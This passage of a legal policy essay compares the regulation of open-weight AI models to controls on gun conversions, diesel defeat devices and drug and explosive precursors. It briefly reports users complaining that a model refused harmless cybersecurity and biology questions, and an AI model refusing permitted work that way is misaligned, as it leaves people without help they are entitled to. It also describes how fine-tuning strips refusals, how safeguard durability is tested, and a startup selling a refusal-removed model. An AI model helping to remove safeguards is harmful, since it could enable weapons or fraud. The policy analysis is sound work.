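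A test of this kind measures how dangerous a model is under the techniques known at the time. Someone may find a better technique a year later, just as someone may invent a new switch for a pistol. California can then halt further sales of the pistol, but if a developer takes down its own copy of the weights, thousands of other copies will remain. The law would therefore have to require a wide margin of safety before publication.

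The duty would also need a minimum capability threshold. Otherwise, a student who published a small experimental model would have to pay for the same tests as OpenAI. Computing power is a reasonable first filter for choosing which original models to test, though it is a poor way to identify a stripped model.

### How well safeguards survive alteration

A duty to resist alteration is only fair if developers can meet it. Their efforts so far fall into two groups.

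Some researchers give a finished model extra training so that later fine-tuning is less likely to remove its safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their method preserved safeguards through hundreds of steps of further training. Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined such defenses in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that modest changes to the test, such as different training settings, could make them fail. They concluded that it is very easy to overestimate a safeguard's durability. A regulator who accepted a developer's own test would probably make that mistake often.

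The other approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defenses had withstood.

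The comparison below includes the physical conversions for scale. Its chip times assume a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier calculation for Llama.

| Product | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy Build Shoot" kit | 21 minutes, first attempt | Working pistol |
| Starter gun | Less than an hour | Fires bullets |
| Ordinary 8-billion-weight model | About 2 minutes of chip time for a million tokens | Can lose most of its refusals |
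| Filtered 6.9-billion-weight model | About 9 hours of chip time for 300 million tokens | Still lacks most of the filtered knowledge |

Nine hours is a big improvement on two minutes, but it is still a short time. Renting the chip at $3 an hour would cost about $27, roughly the price of a Glock switch. A modifier who ran one chip for a week could process about 20 times as much text as the researchers tried, and their results don't show whether the filtering would survive that. The modifier would also need to find that much relevant text, which may be the harder part.

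O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection when a model is connected to a search engine. Filtering suits subjects that depend on specialized knowledge, but a model doesn't need such knowledge to write a convincing scam email, and a developer could not remove that ability without damaging the model's ordinary writing. Filtering would also hurt some lawful users, since a vaccine researcher may need the same biology that it removes.

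Even so, several *Deep Ignorance* researchers joined Casper in 2026 in judging that enough fine-tuning defeats any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make conversion harder for a few subjects where the harm could be enormous, such as biological weapons. A statute that required models to be impossible to convert would in effect ban open weights, and legislators who want that ban should say so.

### Models published without safeguards

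Some open-weight models need no conversion, including the pretrained versions that developers often publish alongside their chat models. A pretrained version is less convenient because it continues text instead of answering questions, but other developers value it as a starting point for their own products.

Others have published chat models without safeguards. When the French company Mistral released its first model in 2023, it described the chat version as a quick demonstration with no moderation mechanism.

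A duty worded as "safeguards must resist removal" would not cover these models, and neither would a ban on removing refusals. The easiest way to comply with the duty would be to publish only the pretrained version.

The Gun Control Act avoids this problem because it covers weapons that already fire as well as those that someone can readily convert. A drafter of AI rules should likewise apply one standard to what a model can supply, whether as released or after a fixed amount of work. The standard would then cover both models that had lost their safeguards and models that never had them, and a developer could meet it by filtering the dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

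### Developers or modifiers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares regulating the company that trains a model with regulating the people who modify it. Modifiers can make a model more capable or weaken its safety features, which can defeat rules that bind only the original developer. But modifiers are a large, varied and fast-growing group, so rules that bind them directly would be hard to enforce and could discourage useful work.

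They consider two alternatives: legislators could require the original developer to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting which modifications are possible, or could use lighter tools, such as voluntary guidance or a clearer statement of how negligence liability applies to modifiers. They expect duties on original developers to be necessary, and think duties on modifiers may also be justified where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

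Their first alternative works well when a developer keeps the weights and lets customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The developer can then screen the training data, test the result and close a customer's account. It can do none of this once it publishes the weights. For open-weight models, a duty to reduce the risks of modification can therefore only affect two decisions the developer makes beforehand, which are what to leave out of the training and whether to publish the weights.

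Regulating the developer has practical advantages. Few companies can train a highly capable model, and those that can are easy to locate, have assets to pay penalties, and can afford testing. A developer is also the only party that can act before copies spread. Regulators already take this approach with vehicles, requiring manufacturers to make some engine settings resistant to tampering.

The main objection, which companies raised against SB 1047, is that a developer would be held responsible for what strangers did with a downloaded model. Such a duty also treats every lawful user as someone who might modify the model, as AB 1127 does with pistol buyers.

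For most models, the law should hold the modifier responsible rather than the developer, since a small model stripped of its safeguards adds little to what is already available. If a model is capable enough that removing its safeguards would create a new kind of danger, punishing the modifier afterwards is too late, so the developer must bear the duty before release. A statute could include both rules and use testing to decide which one applies to a model.

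### Whether to restrict open weights at all

Critics of open weights argue that publication is the one step nobody can reverse. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that for some future models the risks of publishing may outweigh the benefits, and that developers could get many of those benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers controlled access. A rule against publishing is also easier to enforce than most rules in this field, because it concerns one act by one identifiable company.

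Defenders of open models reply that open weights let people study a model closely, run it without sending private data to a company, and adapt it without permission from the few companies that build the strongest models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the danger of an open model should be measured by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. They found that the research available then was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

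In July 2024, the U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. That was reasonable for the models of 2024. But the approach depends on officials noticing the growing risk before a company publishes the first model dangerous enough to restrict, because a restriction adopted afterward would apply only to later models.

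Marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available, is the more useful standard for a drafter because it can be tested model by model and explains why the same rule should treat two models differently. Most open-weight models add little risk, so this standard weighs against a general ban. But when a model is far more capable than anything already published, the marginal risk of a copy with its safeguards removed is close to the full risk from the model's capabilities.

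## Reaching installers and sellers: emissions defeat devices

Some people remove safeguards from AI models as a business, and American law has dealt for years with a similar trade in removing emission controls from diesel trucks. Truck owners usually pay a shop to do it or buy a kit online. Much of the work is changing software, and small companies advertise it openly, which makes this trade the closest physical precedent for selling AI models without safeguards.

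### Tampering and defeat devices

Section 203(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act creates two offenses. The tampering offense covers anyone who removes or disables an emission control. The defeat-device offense covers anyone who makes, sells, offers or installs a part if "a principal effect" of the part is to "bypass, defeat, or render inoperative" a control. The person must know, or have reason to know, that buyers will use it that way.

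The phrase "a principal effect" is much broader than the federal wording on gun parts, which covers a part only if it is "solely and exclusively" for conversion. A tuner that defeats the emission controls and also improves the throttle response is still a defeat device. The test also depends on what the part does, regardless of why buyers want it, and few of them want more pollution. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a civil suit against the Canadian seller KX Wheels, lists the usual attractions as more power, better fuel economy and lower maintenance costs, and alleges that the products deliver these by defeating the controls.

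The offense covers software because the statute protects any "device or element of design," and EPA's regulations define an element of design to include computer software and engine settings. A modern diesel needs both hardware and software to run cleanly. It sends some exhaust back through the engine to lower the combustion temperature, traps soot in a filter, and uses a urea-based fluid to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. An onboard diagnostic system monitors these parts and turns on the "check engine" light when one fails.

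A shop that cuts out the filter therefore has to change the software too, or the truck will report a fault. The trade calls the software a "tune" and the combined job a "delete." Sellers can email a tune to a customer, and some work on the truck remotely. Reichley (2026), in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*, describes a business that took in $4.3 million over two years by remotely disabling trucks' monitoring software, at up to $4,500 a truck. Prosecutors said its owner did this from home.

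*Testimony of Justin A. Savage* (2025), a statement to Congress by a lawyer who represents the aftermarket parts industry, gives the maximum civil penalty for tampering as $59,114 for a manufacturer or dealer and $5,911 for anyone else. The maximum for selling defeat devices is also $5,911 per device. The government accuses KX Wheels of selling at least 1,770 pieces of hardware and 1,839 tunes since March 2020. If a court found the company liable for all of them, the maximum penalty would be about $21 million.

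In October 2023, inspectors found 279 hardware devices in KX Wheels shipments at two border crossings in Washington State. The complaint does not describe any seizures of tunes, which do not have to pass through customs.

### The scale of the trade

EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated that owners and shops had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 heavy diesel pickups in about a decade. Over their lifetimes, those trucks would emit more than 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides, about a ton per truck, and 5,000 tons of extra soot and other particles. The tampered trucks made up roughly 15% of the country's diesel trucks originally certified with emission controls, according to DieselNet, a technical site on diesel engines. Green Car Reports' *Illegal emissions tampering on diesel trucks is rampant* quotes a passage that equates the extra nitrogen oxides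 with the output of 9 million additional trucks with working controls.

EPA drew these figures from sellers it had already investigated and did not try to estimate how common tampering was nationally. The true number of altered trucks is probably higher, since some sellers escaped investigation.

One of the largest known sellers was Rudy's Performance Parts, a North Carolina company owned by Aaron Rudolf. Its best-selling product was a "delete tuner" made by another company. When that company stopped making it, Rudy's paid a software technician to convert other tuners into imitations. After the technician quit in December 2016, Rudy's bought a laptop loaded with the conversion software for $850,000 and made the imitations itself until July 2018. It sold about 43,900 of them for some $33 million, according to the Justice Department's *North Carolina Auto Parts Seller and Its Owner to Pay $10M*.

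Rudy's made or sold more than 250,000 defeat devices, including hardware, between 2014 and 2019. In 2024 the company and Rudolf agreed to a $7 million civil penalty, which the government based on what they could afford. Both also pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Clean Air Act. The company received a $2.4 million fine, and Rudolf a $600,000 fine and three years' probation. The penalties and fines totaled $10 million, or about $40 a device, while the imitation tuners had sold for about $750 each.

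EPA's *Rudy’s Performance Parts, Inc., and Aaron Rudolf Clean Air Act Settlement* compares the pollution from these devices to adding over 11 million vehicles to the roads, but the Justice Department's announcement of the same settlement gives the figure as over 1 million. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with EPA's 2020 study, which estimated that all the trucks it counted had the effect of adding 9 million vehicles.

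The settlement also required Rudy's to destroy its remaining defeat devices, stop providing technical support and honoring warranties for those it had sold, and notify dealers and known customers that the devices were illegal. It barred Rudy's from selling or transferring the intellectual property behind them. Similar terms would work fairly well against a company that sells AI models with their safeguards removed, because buyers who rely on updates and support would be worse off without them. But EPA's list of terms does not include tracing and repairing customers' trucks, and recalling model weights that customers had already downloaded would be at least as hard.

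### Making trucks harder to alter

EPA also requires manufacturers to make some alterations difficult. When it tests a vehicle before sale, it may move any adjustable part, such as the mixture screw on an old carburetor, to any position that a mechanic could reach, and the vehicle must still meet the emission limits. Many manufacturers sealed the screw instead of making an engine that ran cleanly at every setting. For engine computers, EPA's rules require manufacturers to make reprogrammable code resistant to tampering, for example by encrypting it.

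The 550,000 altered trucks show the limits of this approach. Someone who gets past a software lock once can sell the result thousands of times, as Rudy's did with its laptop. This weakness is greater for tamper-resistant AI models, because researchers who get past the safeguards often publish their methods for free.

Manufacturers' locks can also prevent legitimate repairs. An independent mechanic who cannot read or rewrite the engine's software may be unable to finish the work, which leaves the owner dependent on the dealer.

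### Racing and repair

One of the trade's two main objections to the law itself concerns racing. The Act defines a motor vehicle as one designed for carrying people or property "on a street or highway," so the definition excludes purpose-built race cars. EPA holds that a street truck remains a motor vehicle after its owner takes it to the track, because its design has not changed. The agency has said it does not pursue owners who can show they use a converted vehicle only for competition. SEMA, the aftermarket industry's trade association, has asked several Congresses to write a racing exemption into the statute.

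Such an exemption is reasonable for owners but easy for sellers to abuse. A seller can print "for racing only" on a box without checking who buys it, and very few of the 550,000 heavy pickups in EPA's study could have been race trucks. A seller of stripped AI models could just as easily write "for research only" on a download page. That label should protect sellers only if they check that the buyer is a researcher.

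The repair objection is about the cost of repairs. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) reports that many convicted mechanics say they were helping people who could not afford to fix their emission systems. The Act already lets a mechanic remove a control to repair or replace it, provided that it works properly afterward. This exception doesn't help an owner who cannot pay for the replacement, but it is a good model for AI. A company that loses a model's refusals during fine-tuning and restores them before release has done much the same as a mechanic who takes out a filter, cleans it and puts it back.

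Since 1974, EPA has also accepted that someone may alter a vehicle if they have a "reasonable basis", such as test results or an engineering analysis, for concluding that emissions will not get worse. Savage supports the policy but says that EPA has increasingly pushed small companies toward California's approval process, which he calls arduous and costly. He would let companies certify their own products and keep the records.

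A reasonable-basis rule would protect businesses that fine-tune AI models for ordinary purposes. A business would have a defense if it ran a published safety test on its altered model and kept the results. Savage's preference for self-certification is more acceptable for AI models than for trucks, since a regulator can easily rerun the test on the same file.

### The end of criminal cases

On January 21, 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered federal prosecutors to drop their pending criminal cases over defeat devices and bring no new ones. The order affected more than a dozen cases and more than 20 investigations, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*.

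The dispute was over which part of the Clean Air Act carries criminal penalties. Both offenses in section 203(a)(3) fall under the part on vehicles, which provides only civil penalties. Prosecutors had relied on section 113(c)(2)(C), which sets up to two years in prison for knowingly tampering with a "monitoring device or method" that the Act requires someone to maintain or follow. They argued that a truck's onboard diagnostic system is such a device. The criminal cases therefore depended on tampering with the diagnostic system, although the pollution came from removing the filter.

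Savage gave Congress several reasons to reject this theory. The diagnostic system checks whether parts are working and does not measure what leaves the exhaust. He said Congress wrote section 113 for factories and power plants, whose owners must report their emissions. In a 1993 memorandum, the EPA told its lawyers that they still could not prosecute repair shops for tampering. He also argued that the theory would make it a felony to keep driving with the "check engine" light on. This argument is weak, because the section punishes people who falsify, tamper with, disable or fail to install a monitor, and a driver who ignores a warning light does none of these. The 1993 memorandum is harder to answer, since the relevant text has not changed.

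The main test was the case of Tracy Coiteux, who owned a truck business in Washington State with her husband. In May 2024 a jury convicted her of conspiracy and 11 violations of the Act, on evidence that the couple routinely directed employees to remove pollution controls and alter the diagnostic systems to hide the removal. Judge Benjamin Settle upheld the verdict. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2024), he reasoned that section 113 applies to any monitoring device required anywhere in the Act, and that a diagnostic system is a monitoring device in the ordinary sense of the words. A federal judge in Virginia also allowed such charges that November, according to Inside EPA's *Second Court Holds Air Act Allows Criminal Vehicle Tampering Charges* (2024).

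Coiteux appealed, and her July 2025 brief gave the Ninth Circuit a chance to become the first appeals court to rule on the theory. The day after Blanche's order, the government asked the court to send the case back so that it could drop the charges. The court sent the case back on February 26 without ruling on the theory, and Judge Settle dismissed it permanently on March 2, according to the docket in *United States v. Coiteux et al*, a page kept by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

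Coiteux's case also shows what "knowingly" means in this kind of statute. She argued that the jury should have had to find that she knew the diagnostic system was a monitoring device that the Act required. Judge Settle held that the government had to prove she knew what she was doing to the trucks, but not that she knew it was illegal. An AI statute should do the same, so that someone who modifies a model and knows it has lost its refusals cannot plead ignorance of the law.

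Some defendants who had already been convicted then got relief. In March a court ended Rudy's probation and canceled its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley, the law firm that represented the company. Savage is a partner there. On July 3 President Trump pardoned nine people, including Rudolf and Matt Geouge, who had sold more than 14,000 defeat devices and kept selling after EPA warned him in 2015.

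### The civil cases that continue

The Justice Department said it would still bring civil cases, and it filed the suit against KX Wheels four months after Blanche's order. Most cases were already civil. In fiscal years 2020 to 2023, when defeat devices were a national priority for EPA, the agency completed 172 civil cases with $55.5 million in penalties and 17 criminal cases with $5.6 million, according to the National Law Review. The criminal cases led to a total of 54 months of prison time.

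Those figures suggest that a law can reach sellers without imposing prison sentences, though they don't show that it deters them. At an average of about $320,000 a case, a civil penalty may be little more than a business expense for a company with millions in sales. Repeat sellers like Geouge are the best reason to have a criminal offense in reserve.

A new administration could also resume prosecutions. The limitation period is five years, so someone who sells a defeat device now could face charges after the next presidential election. Many states have their own laws against tampering, and some are enforcing them more actively. Private groups can sue under the Clean Air Act, and a Utah physicians' group won such a case against the stars of the television show *Diesel Brothers*. An AI law should copy this arrangement and let state attorneys general bring cases, so that one federal memo cannot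 end enforcement.

The penalty per device, however, would be a poor fit for AI. A diesel shop earns money on each of the hundreds or thousands of tunes it sells. A hobbyist who posts a stripped model for free might see 1,000 downloads in a week and, at $5,911 each, face a penalty of $5.9 million. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers might hand over no copies. A penalty based on revenue, with a fixed daily sum for sellers who charge nothing, would better match the size of the business.

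### Abliteration.ai

Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, California, is the clearest commercial counterpart to a diesel shop. Around the start of September 2026, it launched a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with most of the refusals removed. Customers use it through a web browser or connect their own software to it. The company says it located and removed the mechanisms behind the refusals and that "everything else is left alone," according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. A company spokesperson said its models still refuse to write child sexual abuse material or text about self-harm.

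The company's *Platform overview* lists its intended customers as cybersecurity teams, "red-teamers" who attack AI systems to find their flaws, companies that moderate online content, and developers who need training data. The company also offers a control layer in which each customer writes rules for what the model may answer. For example, a customer can allow attack code for its own security team and block requests to harass someone.

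These customers have a real need. Gizmodo notes that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, many users complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. A co-founder of Abliteration.ai said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible." But the company had no robust identity checks, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, so its customer list names the intended users without limiting who can sign up. On another page of its site, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the company promises to keep no record of what customers ask or receive, which would make it hard for an investigator to learn how anyone had used the service.

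The elements of the defeat-device offense apply to the two companies as follows. The column on KX Wheels gives the government's allegations.

| Element | KX Wheels | Abliteration.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Makes, sells or installs | Sold hardware and tunes online | Altered a model and sells access to it |
| A part for a motor vehicle | Pipes, plates and software | No part changes hands; the company runs the model |
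| Principal effect | Defeats emission controls | Removes refusals and, by its own account, changes nothing else |
| Knows or should know | EPA sent a notice in 2021 | Advertises the missing refusals |
| Control installed under federal rules | Listed in the vehicle's certificate | **None** |

Principal effect is the easiest element to prove because the company's advertising provides the evidence. The company's good intentions would be no defense, just as a tuner cannot avoid liability by saying that the customer wanted better mileage, because in both cases the benefit comes from defeating the control. The test would also close the gap in the gun-parts wording, since a modifier could not avoid liability by adding a harmless new skill to a stripped model.

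The second row needs only a small change in wording. An AI statute should add "provides access to" to the list of forbidden acts, because selling access to a stripped model is more like renting out an altered truck by the hour than selling a tune. Abliteration.ai would be liable even without this change because it altered the model itself, but a company that rented out somebody else's stripped model would have neither altered it nor sold a part. Sites that only store what other people upload need a separate rule.

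"Should know" is a harder standard to apply to companies that fine-tune models for customers, because a professional could hardly claim not to know that harmless training data can remove refusals. The principal-effect test might not protect such a company either, because purpose is irrelevant under that test. These companies would therefore need the reasonable-basis defense, which would protect those that tested the model and restored its refusals but not those that never checked.

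### No certified model to compare with

Most of the offense transfers to AI, but the last row of the table shows a serious problem. Tampering laws depend on comparing a vehicle with the version the government approved, and no government has approved an AI model in that sense.

Before a manufacturer can sell a new vehicle in the United States, it must get a certificate of conformity from EPA. Its application describes each emission control, lists engine settings such as fuel pressure and timing, and must show that the controls together will keep the vehicle within emission limits for its useful life. The certificate covers only vehicles that match this description in all material respects. In a case like KX Wheels, the government can therefore use the application to show what the control was and cite the legal limit the control helped the vehicle meet.

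Z.ai did not have to file anything like this for GLM-5.3. It decided which requests the model should decline, and it could have published the model with no refusals. A statute that simply forbade "defeating a safeguard" would therefore protect whatever safeguards the developer had chosen, which is also the problem with licenses, and its strength would vary from model to model.

A certified baseline for AI models would need at least the following:

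1. **A standard set by law.** It would list the subjects, as in the behavioral test described earlier, and set the highest acceptable rate of failure. A limit of zero would exclude nearly every current model, since intact models also give some usable help.
2. **A filed description.** The developer would state which safeguards the model has and how it performs on the standard's test, and would deposit a copy of the weights.
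3. **A test that others can repeat.** Regulators, courts and modifiers would need to measure an altered model in the same way as the original.
4. **A way to link copies to originals.** A digital fingerprint can show that a file has changed, but every compressed or fine-tuned copy has a different one, so the fingerprint cannot tell a stripped model from an improved one. Sellers would have to declare which certified model theirs came from.
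5. **A rule against uncertified models.** Without one, a modifier could start from a model that nobody had certified.

Vehicle regulators also accept imperfect products, so the failure rate is less of an obstacle than it seems. Savage notes that California will certify a vehicle whose diagnostic system cannot detect some faults if the manufacturer pays $25 to $50 for each gap, up to $500 a vehicle. He sees this as a double standard that favors large manufacturers over small shops. The practice also shows that a certificate can record known weaknesses and still define what the law protects.

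The rule against uncertified models would be the hardest to establish. Vehicle certification works because a fairly small number of manufacturers ship large, visible objects through ports and dealers. AI models have far more publishers, and anyone can download weights from a foreign site. A legislature could therefore reasonably require certificates only for models above the capability threshold described earlier.

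Below that threshold, the statute could use the unaltered model as the baseline without certifying it. Sellers usually name the original as a selling point, as Abliteration.ai does with GLM-5.3. A regulator could run the same test on both models and compare their answers on the listed subjects. The seller would be liable if its version gave usable help that the original withheld, and if that was a principal effect of the change. This approach has the weaknesses already described of any test relative to the original, but it could work without a licensing system and would cover the businesses most like Rudy's, which take someone else's product, remove the controls and charge for the result.

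## Controlling ingredients: drug, explosives and chemical weapons precursors

Emissions law applies to people who sell conversions. A legislature can also act earlier by controlling the materials needed to make something harmful, but most buyers of these precursors have an ordinary use for them. American drug law identifies the others mainly by how much they buy. European explosives law relies more on the concentration of the substance, and the Chemical Weapons Convention on the holder's purpose.

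### Lists, registration and purchase limits

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) keeps two lists of chemicals under the Controlled Substances Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Listed Chemicals and Federal Regulation of Controlled Substance Precursors* (2023), List I chemicals have lawful uses but are important to making drugs illegally. List II consists mostly of solvents and other processing chemicals, such as acetone. Anyone who makes or distributes a List I chemical must register with the DEA, which can refuse or revoke the registration. Making or distributing List II chemicals does not require registration.

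The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988, which began this system, made a similar division. According to a memorandum on the Office of Justice Programs site, a "precursor" becomes part of the finished drug, while an "essential" chemical only helps to make it.

Sellers do much of the policing. The U.S. Code's *Regulation of listed chemicals and certain machines* requires them to identify the other party to a transaction and keep a record of it for two years. They must report any sale that involves an extraordinary quantity, an uncommon method of payment or anything else that suggests the buyer will break the drug laws. If the Attorney General has given them a description of a particular person, they also need approval to complete a sale to that person.

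Pseudoephedrine suits this kind of control because making it requires a complex industrial process, so production is concentrated in fairly few places, as Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* Home producers of methamphetamine have to get their pseudoephedrine from someone else.

The retail limits described earlier, 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, come from the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005. The daily limit applies to the store and the 30-day limit to the buyer. Someone who buys 3.6 grams at each of three stores in one day commits an offense, because the total is 10.8 grams, but the stores do not. The buyer faces up to a year in prison and a fine of at least $1,000. Mail-order sellers face a stricter limit of 7.5 grams per customer in 30 days.

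The limits rarely affect people with colds. The usual maximum adult dose of pseudoephedrine is 240 milligrams a day, so 3.6 grams lasts 15 days and 9 grams lasts more than a month. Someone making methamphetamine in any quantity needs much more. Quantity limits depend on this difference between what ordinary users and misusers need.

The eCFR's *Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006) also requires each store to train its sales staff and certify every year that it has done so, for a $21 fee. A customer who lies in the logbook risks up to five years in prison. To protect customers, the rules let officials and stores use the logbook only to enforce the law or recall a product. A store that shares it with the police in good faith is generally safe from lawsuits.

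Congress took almost two decades to arrive at these rules. According to Dobkin and colleagues, producers responded to each earlier law by switching to a source it didn't cover.

| Act | What it controlled | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder | Tablets and other processed forms |
| 1993 | Ephedrine tablets | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
| 1996 | Sales of more than about 24 grams | Blister packs |
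| 2000 | Sales of more than 9 grams | Blister packs |
| 2005 | All retail sales, with daily and 30-day limits | Methamphetamine made abroad |

### What the American controls achieved

Closing suppliers produced the most dramatic success. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two companies that had apparently provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the United States. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied the effects in *The War on Drugs*.

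| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

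Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime, one of the results officials had hoped for. The market recovered because producers found other sources. According to an abstract from the Office of Justice Programs, they turned to substitute precursors and diverted shipments from distributors in the United States and abroad.

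The benefits were large but lasted at most a year and a half. Few drug markets have ever had a bigger shock, so the episode is a poor guide to what an ordinary rule would do.

The retail limits are a better guide. Thirty-five states restricted sales of cold medicine at different dates between 2004 and 2006, before the federal act covered the whole country. Dobkin and colleagues used the staggered dates to separate the effect of the laws from national trends. They estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine labs by 36%. The estimated fall was 32% for the smallest labs and 54% for those that could make two to eight ounces at a time. For the largest labs it was 22%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

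The DEA told Congress in 2007 that the number of labs had fallen 41% in 2006. That figure includes a decline that began before most of the laws took effect, so 36% is the better estimate of the laws' effect. That estimate might be slightly low, because police sometimes used the logbooks to find labs, and the researchers could count only discovered labs.

American production capacity fell by about a quarter, but the price of methamphetamine did not rise, and the share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive for it did not change. This is probably because small labs supplied only about a third of American consumption, by the DEA's estimate for 2004, and producers in Mexico could make up the difference. Mississippi went further and required a prescription for the medicines. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that the number of small labs there fell by 65%, again with no effect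 on price.

Foreign methamphetamine then became cheaper and purer. According to DEA figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, American production fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015. But from 2007 to 2015, the price of a pure gram dropped from $152 to $66, and average purity rose from 56% to 92%. Retail limits probably did not cause the lower prices and higher purity, but they could not prevent them.

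The laws still did some good by reducing the number of home labs, which catch fire and leave toxic waste for neighbors and children. That is worthwhile even if people use just as much of the drug. A law on AI ingredients would have no equivalent benefit, because removing a model's safeguards at home doesn't endanger the neighbors. Users can also download a model with its safeguards already removed, much as methamphetamine users could switch to the imported drug.

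### Concentration limits and licenses

Explosives precursors include hydrogen peroxide, which people use to bleach hair and disinfect pools. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), members of the public can buy it freely at concentrations up to 12%. National governments may license people to buy it at up to 35%, and no private person may have anything stronger. For some other restricted chemicals, governments may not issue licenses to the public.

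A license applicant must show a genuine need that a weaker product would not meet. Authorities must also run a security screening that includes a criminal record check, according to EUbusiness. The limits do not apply to businesses and farmers, but sellers must ask them about their trade and intended use.

Sellers throughout the supply chain must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, according to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019). The regulation's warning signs include a customer who cannot plausibly explain the purchase, wants an unusual combination of products, refuses to show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Online marketplaces have a similar reporting duty.

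It is hard to measure whether the regulation prevents bombings. Each year governments send the Commission figures on suspicious transactions, thefts and licenses, but more reports could mean either more would-be bombers or more alert shopkeepers. Attacks with homemade explosives are also too rare for the kind of before-and-after study that economists made of methamphetamine. The regulation required the Commission to evaluate it by February 2026. Such an evaluation can show whether shops comply and what it costs them, but it is unlikely to produce a credible estimate of how many attacks the regulation prevented.

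Europe's experience with drug precursors is more instructive about evasion. When authorities list a chemical, producers often switch to a "designer precursor," a closely related chemical that has little or no lawful use and that they can easily turn into the listed one. In a December 2025 assessment, the European Commission weighed several ways of listing these substitutes. The EU's drugs agency assessed nine precursors in 2025, and EU controls on them took effect on September 18, 2026 (EUDA, 2026), which gave producers months to look for replacements.

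Two committees of the European Parliament voted 85 to four in November for a broader approach. It would ban designer precursors as a class, with safeguards for legitimate research, and require online marketplaces to check that a seller is authorized before a listing goes live (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade*, 2026).

### The purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention

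The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, avoids the problem of substitutes because its ban does not depend on a list. It defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors, except those intended for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes." Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

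The definition has a subjective part, what the holder intends, and an objective part, whether the kind and amount of chemical fit that intention. A laboratory that keeps a tiny sample of a nerve agent to test gas masks satisfies both. The same laboratory would fail the objective part if it kept a hundred kilograms, even if its director said it was all for testing gas masks.

The Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and which factories international inspectors may visit. A chemical that is not on any schedule is still a weapon if someone holds it in order to poison people.

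The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban also covers chemicals that are not on its schedules. Chlorine is unscheduled because industry uses enormous amounts of it, but international investigators could still treat its use in Syria as use of a chemical weapon. In March 2018 attackers poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent. The attack violated the Convention even though the member states did not add Novichoks to the schedules until November 2019.

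A purpose test can also reach too far. Congress copied the definition into criminal law, and prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist who spread irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a woman who had become pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb, and Bond was sentenced to six years in prison. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that Congress had not clearly meant to make a local assault a chemical weapons crime. An AI law with a purpose test therefore needs limits, such as a list of subjects and a minimum level of danger, so that it does not cover every unpleasant use of a model.

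### Testing the AI ingredients

The original weights, computing power, hazardous training data and a fine-tuning service could each count as an ingredient of a stripped model. Precursor controls work best on an ingredient that is scarce, that officials can measure, that passes through a seller who can see the buyer, and that only one person can use at a time.

| Ingredient | Scarce | Measurable | Seller sees the buyer | One place at a time |
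|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoephedrine, for comparison | Yes | Yes, by weight | Yes | Yes |
| Published weights | No | Poorly | Rarely | No |
| Computing power | Only in very large amounts | Yes | If rented | Yes |
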